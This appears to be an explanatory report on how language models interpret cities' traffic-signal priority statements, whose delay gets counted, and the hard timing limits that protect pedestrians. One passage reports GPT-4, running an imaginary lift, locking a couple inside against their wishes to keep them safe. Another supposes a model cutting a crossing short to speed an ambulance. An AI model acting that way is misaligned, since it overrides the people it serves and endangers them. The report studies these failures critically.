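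One argument for vagueness in law doesn't transfer well to a priority statement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) cites the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin's argument that a little legal "fog" keeps people attentive. Her evidence comes from "shared space" streets, where planners remove markings and signals so that drivers have to watch for people on foot, which can reduce speeds and accidents. Drivers on those streets can see the uncertainty and respond to it, whereas drivers at a signal see only red or green.

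Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry about what happens when a language model applies a vague term. The model usually gives one answer, which settles a question that people had left open, often without anyone noticing. Courts and agencies also settle vague terms, but their decisions have known authors, follow recognised procedures and can be appealed. With a language model, the power to decide what the term means passes from officials who answer to the public to the companies that design and deploy the model.

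Their argument fits traffic signals well, though it is conceptual and they don't measure how much harm results. Once the signal is running, it may put either the shopkeepers' or the parents' interests second, even though the council never voted on which should come first.

Training a controller on a language model's judgements adds a further problem, because those judgements settle what the standard means before any real driver arrives. That meaning is then as fixed as a rule, but nobody can look it up.

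### How consistently models interpret rules

A study by He and colleagues applies the methods courts use to interpret laws to written instructions for AI. They gave five models 56 rules adapted from the AI company Anthropic's principles for its own models, and asked whether 1,000 chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest on more than half of the conversations. Requiring all five models to agree is a strict test, and stronger models have since replaced these. Still, the broadest rules produced the most disagreement. The models split in over 85 percent of cases on a duty to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit."

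In the same work, he and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. GPT-4 made two decisions, each based on a possible reading of "harm". After a passenger mentioned a strict lockdown against a deadly virus, a couple asked for the lobby, and GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later let them out because holding them longer risked doing more harm than good.

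More recent models also have trouble when several rules apply at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 500 conversations. The test used 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The models judged each conversation against the rules one at a time and then together. With two rules, the combined verdict contradicted the separate ones in roughly 10 to 30 percent of conversations, rising to 40 to 80 percent with all 57.

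In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation when the same rule appeared alongside the other 56.

Part of the increase is probably arithmetic, since a model that judges 57 rules separately has 57 chances to report a stray violation. But Liao and colleagues also compared the verdicts rule by rule. Verdicts shifted significantly on 65 to 79 percent of the rules, depending on the model, and almost all the shifts were towards leniency. If a city surrounds the Main Street statement with goals for buses, noise and emissions, the model may become more forgiving about pedestrian safety even if nobody edits the statement.

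### Small changes of wording

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered a loss, using 138 scenarios and nine wordings of each question. Some changes were tiny, such as "no or yes" in place of "yes or no". Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same answer under all nine wordings.

Several of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the answers were unanimous only a third of the time. The test used old, mostly small models and took the first word of each answer as the verdict, with no reasoning beforehand. Current models are probably more consistent.

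Purushothama and colleagues also warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the outcome rewords a question until the model gives the answer they want. An official with a traffic simulator could do the same with a priority statement. The council would see only the final wording, which might look neutral.

### An unchanged sentence under a different model

Changing the model can also change how a city's priority sentence is interpreted, even if the wording stays the same. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small models judged whether an AI system's work won, tied or lost in a series of comparisons. These options are similar to the three labels used to train a traffic controller. Any two of the models agreed on the exact outcome only 72 to 77 percent of the time.

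A newer model can reverse an older model's verdict. *VibeGame* (2026), which presents a system for building video games from written prompts, used language models to score the results. One racing game had to offer "at least 10 distinct tracks" with different layouts, and its menu showed twelve. GPT-5.5 scored the game between 0.9 and 1.0 on this requirement. GPT-6.1-Sol scored it 0.0 because the twelve pictures reused four layouts.

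*VibeGame* presents the older verdict as a mistake. The example was chosen to show the older model's flaws, so it doesn't indicate how often such reversals happen. Changing the judge also changed the overall ranking of the competing systems. Even an update that corrects a mistake changes who waits at a city's traffic signals.

If the language model picks phases or adjusts settings, updating it can change the signal timing the same day, but a controller trained from its labels stays the same until the city retrains it. The purchasing contract determines whether a supplier may replace the model without asking the city.

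### Numbers and clearer words

The most direct remedy is to replace words with numbers. The Main Street statement could require an average speed of at least 25 kilometres per hour from 7 to 9 a.m. and at least 26 seconds to cross. But a number removes doubt only about the word it replaces. The racing game's requirement contained a number, and the two verdicts still differed over "distinct". If numbers replace every doubtful word, engineers can enter them in an ordinary controller and don't need a language model to interpret the wording.

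Clearer wording can help even without numbers. He and colleagues had a model rewrite five contested rules until twelve different ways of reading them led to nearly the same verdicts. But the rewriting weakened one rule from a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty to a duty not to promote or condone them. Most of the seven people who reviewed the chosen revisions saw no substantial shift in meaning.

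"Do not endanger pedestrians" is easier to apply consistently than "keep pedestrians safe", but a city that chooses the first wording may accidentally drop any requirement to lengthen a crossing time.

### Worked examples

Officials can also attach worked examples to the statement. For instance, they could specify that when 20 cars are queued on Main Street at 5:30 p.m. and a slow walker is halfway across, the cars wait. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how AI models for robots recognise and respond to danger, gives some reason to think this would work. Its judging model received reference answers and stated criteria, and replacing that model with either of two others changed the scores by at most 1.5 percentage points.

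An overall score can hide individual changes that cancel each other out. Reference answers about a dangerous robot are also easier to write than ones about a dispute between drivers and pedestrians.

Models can also agree with one another but interpret the words differently from people. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a study of safety in models that handle images, measured agreement using kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5 scored 0.82 and 0.83 with two other models, but 0.68 with human annotators who used the same criteria. Several models could therefore agree on what makes a crossing "safe" while residents understood it differently. The examples need to come from people, and someone should check the model's answers to new cases against people's answers.

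### A ranked order of goals

Ranking the goals determines which one takes priority when they conflict. When Liao and colleagues used a program to rewrite their 57 rules, the two best versions both added instructions about which rules take precedence. These versions removed contradictions in 18 and 21 percent of the test conversations and introduced new ones in 4 percent.

Ranking the rules does not by itself prevent contradictions, since the models also contradicted themselves when the rules kept OpenAI's original hierarchy. Making the models go through the rules one by one helped three of them and made two worse. Extra training helped more, cutting one model's rate of contradiction from 71 to 38 percent, but few cities could do that training themselves.

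A strict ranking can also make the model ignore lower priorities entirely. If pedestrian safety always comes first, the best signal is one that never lets a car through. The ranking therefore needs a number that marks when the first goal has been met, such as 26 seconds to cross. Once the signal meets that goal, the model can consider traffic speed on Main Street.

### A fixed test set

None of these remedies would reveal that a model update had changed how the model interprets the wording. To check for this, a city could write a few hundred traffic situations, record the answer it wants for each, and rerun the set whenever the supplier changes the model or anyone edits the prompt. It should run each situation several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

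*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a test of twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios in which values conflicted. Where the models disagreed most, their answers broke the written specification 5 to 13 times as often. Disagreement between models is therefore an easily obtained sign of a gap in the wording, and it suggests which situations are worth including. A city that trains a controller from a model's labels could also have someone read a sample of the comparisons the model left undecided, and amend the statement.

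Even if a new model passes the test, small differences in its labels can add up during training, so engineers would also have to rerun the traffic simulation. The test can also catch changes only in situations that someone thought to include, and it probably won't include the market on Main Street until the first market day.

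## Whose waiting is counted

Even if every model interprets a city's instruction to "keep average delay as low as possible" the same way, the signal timing will depend on whose delay goes into the average.

Whose waiting is counted depends on who appears in the data and how much weight each person carries. A controller cannot favour people its sensors miss. A city can get the data right and the weighting wrong, or the reverse. For example, it might put good cameras at every crossing but judge its timing plans by vehicle speed.

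### Two timing plans for one junction

Take an invented junction where a main street carries 1,400 vehicles an hour and a side street carries 100. Another 200 people an hour cross the main street on foot while the side street has its green light. An engineer is choosing between two plans:

- Plan A has a 60-second cycle, with 32 seconds of green for the main street and 20 for the side street.
- Plan B has a 120-second cycle, with 88 seconds for the main street and 24 for the side street.

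Both plans lose 8 seconds per cycle to changes between phases. Plan B makes those changes half as often, so it has more green time. In both plans, pedestrians can start crossing during 11 seconds of each cycle.

If pedestrians arrive evenly, their average delay is

(C − g)² / 2C

where C is the length of the cycle and g is the time in each cycle when they can set off. This is the share who arrive at the wrong time, (C − g)/C, multiplied by their average wait, (C − g)/2.

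Vehicles need a correction, because a driver who arrives just after the light turns green may still be stuck behind the queue:

(C − g)² / 2C(1 − v/s)

Here v is the number of vehicles arriving per hour and s is the saturation flow, the rate at which a queue drives off during a green light. The saturation flow is 3,600 vehicles an hour for the main street and 1,800 for the side street. For the main street under Plan A, v/s is 0.39, so the average delay is 28² / (2 × 60 × 0.61), or about 10.7 seconds.

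| Average delay | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Main-street vehicles | 10.7 s | 7.0 s |
| Side-street vehicles | 14.1 s | 40.7 s |
| All vehicles | 10.9 s | 9.2 s |
| Pedestrians | 20.0 s | 49.5 s |
| Everyone, with one person per vehicle | 12.0 s | 14.0 s |

An engineer who looks only at vehicles will choose Plan B, which cuts average vehicle delay by 16 percent. Plan A has the lower average delay once the 200 pedestrians are included. Both choices follow the instruction to keep average delay low.

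The formulas leave out the extra delay caused by vehicles arriving in bunches. This delay would be greater under Plan A, where main-street traffic uses 73 percent of the green capacity, compared with 53 percent under Plan B. So Plan A's lead would be narrower on a real street.

### Four ways to add up the waiting

The table compares the plans in four ways other than average delay. For each stream of traffic, q is the number of vehicles per hour, n is the number of people per hour and d is the average delay. The variable w is the weight given to each person, and t is one person's wait. Σ means the sum over all streams. Every weight is 1 for now.

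| Measure | Formula | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total vehicle delay per hour | V = Σ qd | 4.5 hours | 3.8 hours | B |
| Total person delay per hour | P = Σ wnd | 5.7 hours | 6.6 hours | A |
| Longest wait | L = largest t | 49 s | 109 s | A |
| Ranked order: keep waits within 60 s, then cut vehicle delay | smallest max(0, L − 60), then smallest V | within the limit | 49 s over | A |

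Total vehicle delay doesn't include the time pedestrians wait, and it can also look good when some drivers are much worse off. Side-street drivers wait nearly three times as long under Plan B, but there are too few of them to change the total much.

Total person delay includes everyone, but it counts many short waits the same as a few long ones that add up to the same time. Plan B saves each main-street driver less than 4 seconds and makes each pedestrian wait about 30 seconds longer. With 200 pedestrians an hour, their added waiting helps give Plan A the lower total. If there were only 80, Plan B would have the lower total, although each pedestrian would still wait about 30 seconds longer.

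Choosing the plan whose longest wait is shortest protects people in small groups, but it ignores every wait except the longest. If a pedestrian had the longest wait, it would favour a plan that cut that wait from 49 seconds to 48 even if every driver on the main street had to wait 10 seconds longer.

The result of a ranked order depends heavily on the number in its first goal. If the city allows waits of up to 120 seconds instead of 60, both plans comply and the system chooses Plan B for its lower vehicle delay. Even with a 60-second goal, the system could still pick a plan with longer waits if every alternative exceeded the goal by more.

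### Bus passengers and weights

So far, each vehicle has counted as one person, so a full bus has counted the same as a car with only a driver. If every vehicle carried 1.5 people, Plan A would still have the lower average delay, at 11.7 seconds compared with 12.5 for Plan B. Plan B would have the lower average delay only if vehicles carried more than about 2.3 people on average.

Buses matter more than that suggests, because everyone on a bus is on the same street. If each bus carries 40 passengers, it would take 23 buses an hour on the main street to make Plan B better for people overall, because each passenger would save less than 4 seconds. On the side street, each passenger loses about 27 seconds under Plan B, so three buses an hour would make Plan A better even if nobody crossed on foot.

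The city can also change the weights. Some people would give pedestrians a weight above 1 because they wait in the rain and may be tempted to cross on red. Others would keep the weights equal because equal weights are easy to explain and hard to manipulate. In this example, with one person per vehicle, Plan A stays ahead as long as each pedestrian counts for more than about 0.43 of a driver.

Bad data can have the same effect as a low weight. If the sensors record only 80 of the 200 pedestrians, the total is the same as if each pedestrian had a weight of 0.4, and Plan B looks better. A council would probably struggle to defend that weight in public, but it could adopt it by accident by buying sensors that miss pedestrians.

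### Equal weights in Melbourne

In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that gives every person a weight of 1. They simulated three junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne, with cars, buses and pedestrians. Their software repeatedly counts the people waiting to cross and everyone inside a vehicle moving at less than 5 kilometres per hour. The controller's reward is the negative of that count, so it learns to keep the count low.

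The count, added up over time, is close to total person delay, but it misses some delay, such as when a signal makes a driver slow from 50 kilometres per hour to 20 without stopping.

The table compares their controller with a fixed-time green wave and with CMRM, another learning method. Each figure is an average over 20 simulated runs.

| Method | Vehicle delay, off-peak | Pedestrian wait, off-peak | Vehicle delay, rush hour | Pedestrian wait, rush hour |
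|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time green wave | 140 s | 316 s | 258 s | 309 s |
| CMRM | 156 s | 46 s | 238 s | 57 s |
| Equal weight per person | 98 s | 77 s | 134 s | 72 s |

Equal weighting gave the best result across all travellers, with off-peak delay averaging 87 seconds per person, compared with 126 under CMRM. But pedestrians waited longer than under CMRM, by 31 seconds off-peak and 15 seconds in rush hour. Zhang and colleagues think this is because people in vehicles greatly outnumbered people on foot, so helping vehicles improved the overall result more.

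They describe CMRM's results as imbalanced. That makes sense if everyone counts equally, but a council that gave pedestrians more weight might prefer CMRM.

The pedestrian figures for the green wave are probably less reliable. Someone at a fixed-time signal should rarely wait more than one cycle, so an average of over five minutes suggests the figure combines several crossings or reflects a quirk of the simulation. The comparison between the two learning methods is more informative.

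### Weights hidden in a formula

A controller can account for pedestrians but still give them less weight without anyone saying so. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (Poudel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a 750-metre road through a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina, with eight sets of signals, seven of them at crossings between junctions. Observed demand was about 2,200 pedestrians and 200 vehicles an hour.

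Poudel and colleagues' reward formula penalizes waiting separately for vehicles and pedestrians. For each group, it multiplies the number waiting by the longest wait, divides the result by a constant, and takes the exponential, so the penalty rises very steeply as queues and waits grow. The constant contains a factor of 8 for vehicles and 10 for pedestrians, which the researchers chose by experiment.

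The exponential magnifies this small difference. At a junction with four approaches, ten pedestrians whose longest wait is 20 seconds add about 148 to the penalty, while ten vehicles in the same situation add about 518. The formula therefore strongly favors clearing the vehicles, even though its stated aim is to serve both groups.

Even so, in the simulation at twice the observed demand, the average wait fell from 6.0 seconds under fixed-time signals to 2.0 seconds for pedestrians, and from 42.6 to 20.5 seconds for vehicles.

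However, the seven crossings between junctions have no signals in real life, and pedestrians there have right of way. Compared with that, the controller left pedestrian waits about the same or slightly shorter and cut vehicle waits by about 20 percent at higher demand. Drivers would therefore get most of the time saved. Pedestrians might be safer, since the simulation without signals produced up to 28 conflicts with vehicles on average.

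*DeCoR* (2026), a simulation study that designs street crossings and signal timing together, tested this exponential formula against two others. All three account for both vehicles and pedestrians. The table shows the reductions relative to the simplest version, which uses the queue and the longest wait without the exponential.

| Formula | Total vehicle wait | Total pedestrian wait | Longest vehicle wait | Longest pedestrian wait |
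|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate version | −50.3% | −5.9% | −21.6% | −1.0% |
| Exponential version | −54.6% | −15.1% | −31.8% | −17.8% |

The intermediate version reduced total waiting more than eight times as much for vehicles as for pedestrians. The exponential version improved on this for both groups, and by more for pedestrians. A city that asked its supplier only whether the system "includes pedestrians" would get the same answer for all three formulas.

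### Fairness among drivers

Side-street drivers can lose out too. In *FairSCOSCA*, Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026) simulated a main road with five junctions in Esslingen, Germany, based on real afternoon traffic. They started from a model of SCOOT and SCATS, two adaptive systems that together run more than 60,000 junctions worldwide. These systems give more green time to the phase that uses its green most fully, which tends to favour the busier road.

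Riehl and colleagues tried two changes. The first reduces the extra green for the busy phase when vehicles on the other approaches have built up a lot of waiting time. The second ends a green early if a driver has just arrived at a red light and faces a long wait, then gives the lost seconds back in the next cycle.

They judged the results by several measures of fairness, including the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same delay and approaches 1 if a few people have nearly all of it.

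| Controller | Average delay | Longest delay | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 325 s | 2,677 s | 0.641 |
| Max-pressure | 145 s | 1,247 s | 0.577 |
| SCOOT/SCATS model | 127 s | 878 s | 0.509 |
| First change | 114 s | 852 s | 0.499 |
| Second change | 129 s | 808 s | 0.496 |

A city that wanted the lowest average delay would choose the first change, while one most concerned about the longest delay would choose the second. But the differences in the longest delay are small compared with its variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 323 seconds for the unmodified system.

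The Gini coefficient is also a flawed target because a controller can lower it by delaying the drivers who wait least, without helping anyone else. Reports need to include average delay next to it.

Riehl and colleagues say the first change also reduced the disadvantage of drivers from side roads, but their figures conflict. Median delay fell for both side-road and main-road drivers, but the gap between them grew from 22 seconds to 31. In a separate breakdown by average delay, the gap shrank from 6 seconds to less than 2, but both groups averaged more than 142 seconds, which is inconsistent with an overall average of 114 for the same trips.

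All of these measures apply to vehicles. The simulation includes 26 bus stops and 11 bus lines, but a delayed bus counts as one vehicle however many people are on it. The simulation has no pedestrians, so a controller could score well on every measure and still make people on foot wait two minutes to cross.

### People missing from the data

The Esslingen study is typical in this respect. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 44 recent papers on controllers that learn to manage several junctions and found only two whose reward included pedestrians. About a quarter used only the length of vehicle queues. Most of this research leaves pedestrians out of the formula, which effectively gives them a weight of zero without anyone having to state it.

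One reason is that vehicles are easier to count. Wire loops register each car, but a push-button sends the same signal for one person as for thirty schoolchildren.

Newer methods can count people on foot but may miss some of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest Bluetooth scanners, which detect devices, so a child without a phone could go uncounted. Poudel and colleagues estimated pedestrian demand from the campus Wi-Fi network. They removed the 11.8 percent of the data that came from devices appearing on fewer than three days a month. They took these devices to belong to visitors and irregular commuters.

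That was reasonable for a study of typical campus travel, but a city that did the same would leave out tourists, hospital visitors and people who come to town once a week to shop.

Even a perfect count includes only the people who turn up. If a crossing is slow or frightening, some people will walk another way, drive, or stay at home. The resulting low count can then seem to justify giving pedestrians less time. Complaint records don't solve this, because some groups complain far more than others. A city that suspects this problem could also count pedestrians on nearby streets or ask residents which crossings they avoid.

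### Whose time live systems report

San Anselmo shows that better sensors do not necessarily lead to better reporting. Because its controller tracks more than cars, the data needed to estimate everyone's delay may already exist. Yet the U.S. Department of Transportation reported that the system saved drivers a combined 91 hours, with no separate figure for bus passengers, cyclists or people on foot. They may have gained as well, since a shorter cycle would help everyone, but the published result doesn't show whether they did.

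The headline results from Shanghai are also about vehicles. In one example from the Shanghai Municipal Government, the AI system traced congestion near Changhai Hospital to its full car park. The city introduced a tidal lane, which changes direction with demand, and average vehicle speed rose from 17.5 to 26.4 kilometres per hour. Many people who walk slowly presumably visit the hospital, but the account leaves out how long they wait to cross and whether faster traffic affected them. The city's work at Wujiaochang is a partial exception because it tracked conflicts between cars and cycles.

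Zou and colleagues report how many drivers Traffic-R1 serves and measure its benefits by queue length and operators' workload. The reward used to train it also measured only simulated vehicle traffic. The experts who review its plans may consider pedestrians' needs, but if they didn't, neither the reward nor the published results would show it.

Because of these omissions, a council reading the results could not tell whether it was looking at something like Plan A or Plan B. To find out, it would need the average and longest pedestrian waits before and after the change, measured at the same hours as the vehicle figures. The omissions don't show that pedestrians are worse off.

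### Gas facilities in the Texas blackouts

Electricity operators also have to decide who goes without when supply runs short. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power plants across Texas while people were turning up their heating. To prevent a complete collapse, the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to disconnect customers. The cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts.

More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power during the cold spell, and at least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the outages. These figures come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which oversees grid reliability.

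The utilities already gave priority to keeping critical customers, such as hospitals and police stations, connected. But most of the gas production and processing facilities that the inquiry surveyed were not registered as critical or otherwise protected. Many power plants burned gas, and the gas facilities needed electricity to supply it, so some of the power cuts intended to save the grid reduced the plants' fuel supply.

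The inquiry identified several reasons for the gap. A state form for registering critical gas facilities excluded "field services", a category that usually includes gas producers, which may have discouraged them from applying. At least one producer had enrolled some of its sites in a programme whose members can be switched off when power is short. ERCOT ordered the cuts but did not carry them out, and it had not anticipated that they would affect the gas supply.

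The missing registrations made an existing crisis worse, by an unknown amount, but they were not the main cause of the blackouts. The inquiry attributes 58 percent of the fall in gas production to freezing and other direct effects of the weather, and 23.5 percent to loss of power. The second figure includes both deliberate cuts and power lines that failed in the storm, which FERC and NERC could not separate. Of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel supply problems, 60 percent had failed or lost output before the cuts began.

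Better wording would not have fixed this, because "Protect critical customers" was already a sensible instruction. A language model that followed it perfectly would have disconnected the same gas facilities if it had worked from the same list. Texas changed the form in March 2021 to cover gas production explicitly, and a new state law set up a committee to map the electricity supply chain. FERC and NERC also recommended that utilities send gas companies the criteria for critical status and ask them to identify the facilities that qualify. A city could similarly look for uncounted pedestrians instead of waiting for them to appear in its data.

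Pedestrians are in a weaker position than the gas companies in one respect. Grid operators felt the resulting fuel shortage when gas facilities lost power, but if a signal makes uncounted pedestrians wait longer, the figures its operators watch may improve, as vehicle delay does under Plan B.

Protecting more people from outages can leave others without power for longer. During the blackouts, some utilities could not rotate the outages because they had too many circuits that they could not switch off, including those reserved for automatic emergency cuts. The same customers stayed without power for many hours or even days. The head of Austin's city utility said it could not reconnect those customers by switching others off, because all the remaining circuits served critical sites such as hospitals and water treatment centres.

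## Limits that no priority may override

The protection for Austin's critical circuits was a hard limit, a minimum or maximum that applies regardless of the priority statement. Traffic signals have several hard limits, most of them older than any AI system.

A weight gives weaker protection, because enough people on the other side can outvote it. Suppose a controller counts one waiting pedestrian as ten drivers. The pedestrian goes ahead of nine cars but has to wait for eleven. If the city raises the weight to 100, it takes 101 cars to keep the pedestrian waiting. Under a hard limit, the controller still adds up everyone's delay, but it may choose only among timings that meet the limit:

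minimise Σ wnd, subject to T ≥ 20 seconds

Here Σ wnd is total person delay, as before, and T is the time people get to cross. A plan that gives them 19 seconds is ruled out, however many drivers it would help.

To be hard, a limit must also be enforced by something that can reject the model's output, such as the signal controller or a filter like the one Shi describes. If an official only adds "never give people less than 20 seconds to cross" to the prompt, the language model has one more sentence to interpret. If engineers only add a penalty for short crossings to the reward, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

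### The layers of protection

The final safeguard is the conflict monitor, which the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) defines as a device that detects and responds to conflicting signals and faulty voltages. If both streets get a green light at once, the monitor can switch the junction to flashing lights at any moment, under the rules in *Signals*, from Florida's transport department (FDOT). The main street then usually gets flashing yellow and the other streets flashing red, according to *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), from California's transport department (Caltrans). The green lights and pedestrian signals go dark, so people on foot have to cross the main street without a pedestrian signal.

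A conflict monitor does nothing about unfair timing. If a model held the main street's green for ten minutes, no two signals would conflict.

The next layer is minimum times. In the United States, many come from the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the national standard for public roads, which every state has adopted in some form. FHWA's *MUTCD* (2023) is the 11th edition. The current version, Revision 1, took effect on 5 March 2026 and made only technical corrections, according to the Federal Register (2026).

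The manual uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Cities add their own rules, such as those in the Boston Transportation Department's *Signal Operations Design Policy* (2023). The table shows which of the main limits are requirements and which are recommendations.

| Limit | What it means | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Red for cars coming at right angles | Lasts while people have a walk signal or a flashing "don't walk" | National requirement |
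| Yellow | Follows a green that is ending, and stays the same length from cycle to cycle within a timing plan | National requirement; 3 to 6 seconds is a recommendation |
| All-red, when every direction is stopped | Engineers decide whether to use it, but the controller may not then shorten it from cycle to cycle | National requirement |
| Buffer before cross-traffic starts | At least 2 seconds of steady "don't walk" | National requirement; Boston uses at least 3 |
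| Clearance time, for people already crossing | Width of the street at 3.5 feet per second | National recommendation for the speed |
| Walk signal | 7 seconds, or as little as 4 where few people cross | National recommendation |
| Minimum green | In Boston, 8 seconds for traffic going straight on and 6 for turns | Local choice |
| Longest wait | No national figure | Local choice |

The limits that prevent collisions between cars are mostly requirements, but those that set how long pedestrians get to cross are mostly recommendations, which an engineer can depart from with a reason. Boston's policy also allows exceptions if someone documents the reason and the department approves. The people who run the AI system therefore have more freedom to depart from these limits than the system does.

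Caltrans (2026) makes an exception for emergency vehicles. When a fire engine or ambulance takes over the signal, the controller may shorten or skip the walk signal and the clearance time, but it may not shorten the yellow. The same chapter recommends an order for competing claims: trains first, then boats, fire engines and ambulances, police cars, light rail and finally buses. A council's written priority of "buses come first" would not change that order.

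In California, a fire station or emergency vehicle can trigger the exception by wire, coded light, radio or a network message. A central AI system could also send a network message, so a city should state whether the model that interprets its priorities may do so. Otherwise, a model given the priority "help ambulances through" might cut short the crossing time while someone is still in the road.

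Other countries draw the line between law and guidance differently. In New Zealand, a national rule requires a steady green pedestrian figure to be followed by either a flashing red one, while people finish crossing, or a steady red one (NZTA, *Signalised pedestrian crossings*). In England, the walking speed used to calculate crossing times is guidance. Engineers traditionally assume 1.2 metres per second, a figure about 70 years old, but councils may use 1 metre per second where they see a need, according to ETA's *Green light for better pedestrian crossing* (2023). Eichler's *Pedestrian crossings lights could stay green longer* (2023) reported that Active Travel England, a government agency, was considering making the slower speed standard.

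### Twenty seconds to cross 45 feet

In Boston, a 45-foot crossing gets at least 20 seconds regardless of how much traffic there is. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, the city's former Chief of Streets, gives that figure in Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. It follows from two of the limits above:

45 feet ÷ 3.5 feet per second = 12.9 seconds

12.9 seconds + 7 seconds of walk signal = 19.9 seconds

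The 7 seconds give people time to notice the signal and step off the kerb. The 12.9 seconds, which include the 3-second buffer, are for someone who steps off at the last permitted moment. The table repeats the calculation for slower walkers.

| Walking speed | Time to cross 45 feet | Total with the walk signal | Where the speed comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 ft/s (1.07 m/s) | 12.9 s | 19.9 s | Boston's standard |
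| 3.0 ft/s (0.91 m/s) | 15.0 s | 22.0 s | Boston's option near schools, hospitals and similar places |
| 2.8 ft/s (0.85 m/s) | 16.1 s | 23.1 s | California's recommendation to consider where older or disabled people often cross |
| 2.5 ft/s (0.77 m/s) | 17.8 s | 24.8 s | Average in a British study of people aged 65 and over |
| 2.3 ft/s (0.70 m/s) | 19.6 s | 26.6 s | Speed that the study's researchers propose |

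The average participant in the British study would need to start within about 2 seconds of the walk signal appearing to finish crossing before the cross-traffic got its green. If they started at the end of the 7 seconds, as the signal permits, they would still have about 12 feet to go, or roughly one traffic lane.

The study measured 1,110 people from two trials. Only 1.5 percent of those with limited mobility walked fast enough at their comfortable pace for a normal British crossing, according to the University of Birmingham's *Slower crossings may help people with reduced mobility, major study says*. Some could presumably hurry, but they would not have to if crossings were planned for 0.7 metres per second, the researchers' proposal described in the University of Bath's *Why didn't the senior citizen cross the road*.

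Caltrans' *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026) reproduces the US manual's second test, which is for slower people. Someone who leaves the push-button as the walk signal appears should be able to reach the far side at 3 feet per second. If there is no button, the engineer adds 6 feet to the distance. Boston's 45-foot crossing therefore counts as 51 feet, which takes 17 seconds to walk, so the existing 20 seconds are enough. With a 7-second walk signal, the test adds time only on streets wider than 105 feet. With a 4-second walk signal, an agency could give people 17 seconds at the Boston crossing and still follow the recommendations.

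A standard protects people only once someone enters it in the signal controller. CTPS's *Fairmount Line Station-Access Analysis* (2017), by the Boston region's transport planning staff, lists one 112-foot crossing with 14 seconds of clearance, so a person would have to run at 8 feet per second to clear it. A second entry for the same junction gives a shorter distance and a speed of about 4 feet per second, so the first may be a measuring or recording error. A city would need to resolve such discrepancies before letting an AI system treat the stored settings as safe minimums.

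### Enough time to cross, after a long wait

None of these minimums guarantees a short wait, because a signal can delay people for a long time and still give them the full crossing time afterwards. *Downtown Boston “signals walk” with Boston Transportation Department*, by the pedestrian advocacy group WalkBoston, describes a visit with city staff to a crossing outside Government Center station, where people had to wait 90 seconds for a walk signal at 9 a.m.

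Boston's policy calls for cycles as short as possible and requires engineers to report pedestrian delay, but its rules for pedestrians set no maximum wait. In neighbouring Cambridge, the city's *Traffic Signals* gives a cycle of no more than 90 seconds at peak times, where possible, and an average pedestrian delay of no more than 40 seconds. With a 90-second cycle and a 7-second walk signal, the delay formula for pedestrians gives an average of 38 seconds, which is within the limit. That limit still allows a wait of 83 seconds for someone who just misses the signal.

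Similarly, Boston's minimum green guarantees drivers on the cross street that a green light will last at least 8 seconds once it starts, but not that it will start. BikeWalk NC's *Understanding Pedestrian Signals* (2015) notes that a signal that responds only to vehicles may never change for a person on foot if no car arrives.

Boston has one rule that would help a busy cross street. Where possible, engineers should keep the ratio of arriving traffic to signal capacity at or below 0.95 on each approach during peak hours. When Zhao and colleagues simulated an instruction to "ensure" north-south throughput, at most 30 percent of the cross-traffic got through, which implies a ratio of at least 3.3. An engineer who checked that plan against Boston's policy would have noticed the problem immediately. The rule does little for a lone driver on a quiet street, though, because one car hardly affects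 the ratio.

Turning cars can also endanger pedestrians. The required red light applies to cars coming at right angles to the crossing, but drivers turning from the parallel street may still have a green. Where protecting pedestrians would lengthen the signal cycle, Boston's policy suggests no special protection for up to 3.5 right turns per cycle, a short head start for pedestrians between 3.5 and 5.5, and full separation from turning cars at 5.5 or more.

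With 200 right-turning cars an hour, a 60-second cycle averages 3.3 turns and a 120-second cycle averages 6.7. An AI system that lengthened the cycle to help the main street could therefore move a crossing from the lowest category to the highest even if traffic stayed the same. The city would have to recheck the turning rule after each such change or cap the cycle length.

### Push-buttons and automatic walk signals

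Many crossings give a walk signal only to people who press a button. Others use automatic recall, which WalkBoston's *Signal Timing Recommendations* (2017) defines as a walk signal in every cycle without the need to press a button. The US manual allows either approach. Caltrans' *Design Features of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) says that where people regularly cross, engineers should provide enough time to cross in every cycle or install pedestrian detectors.

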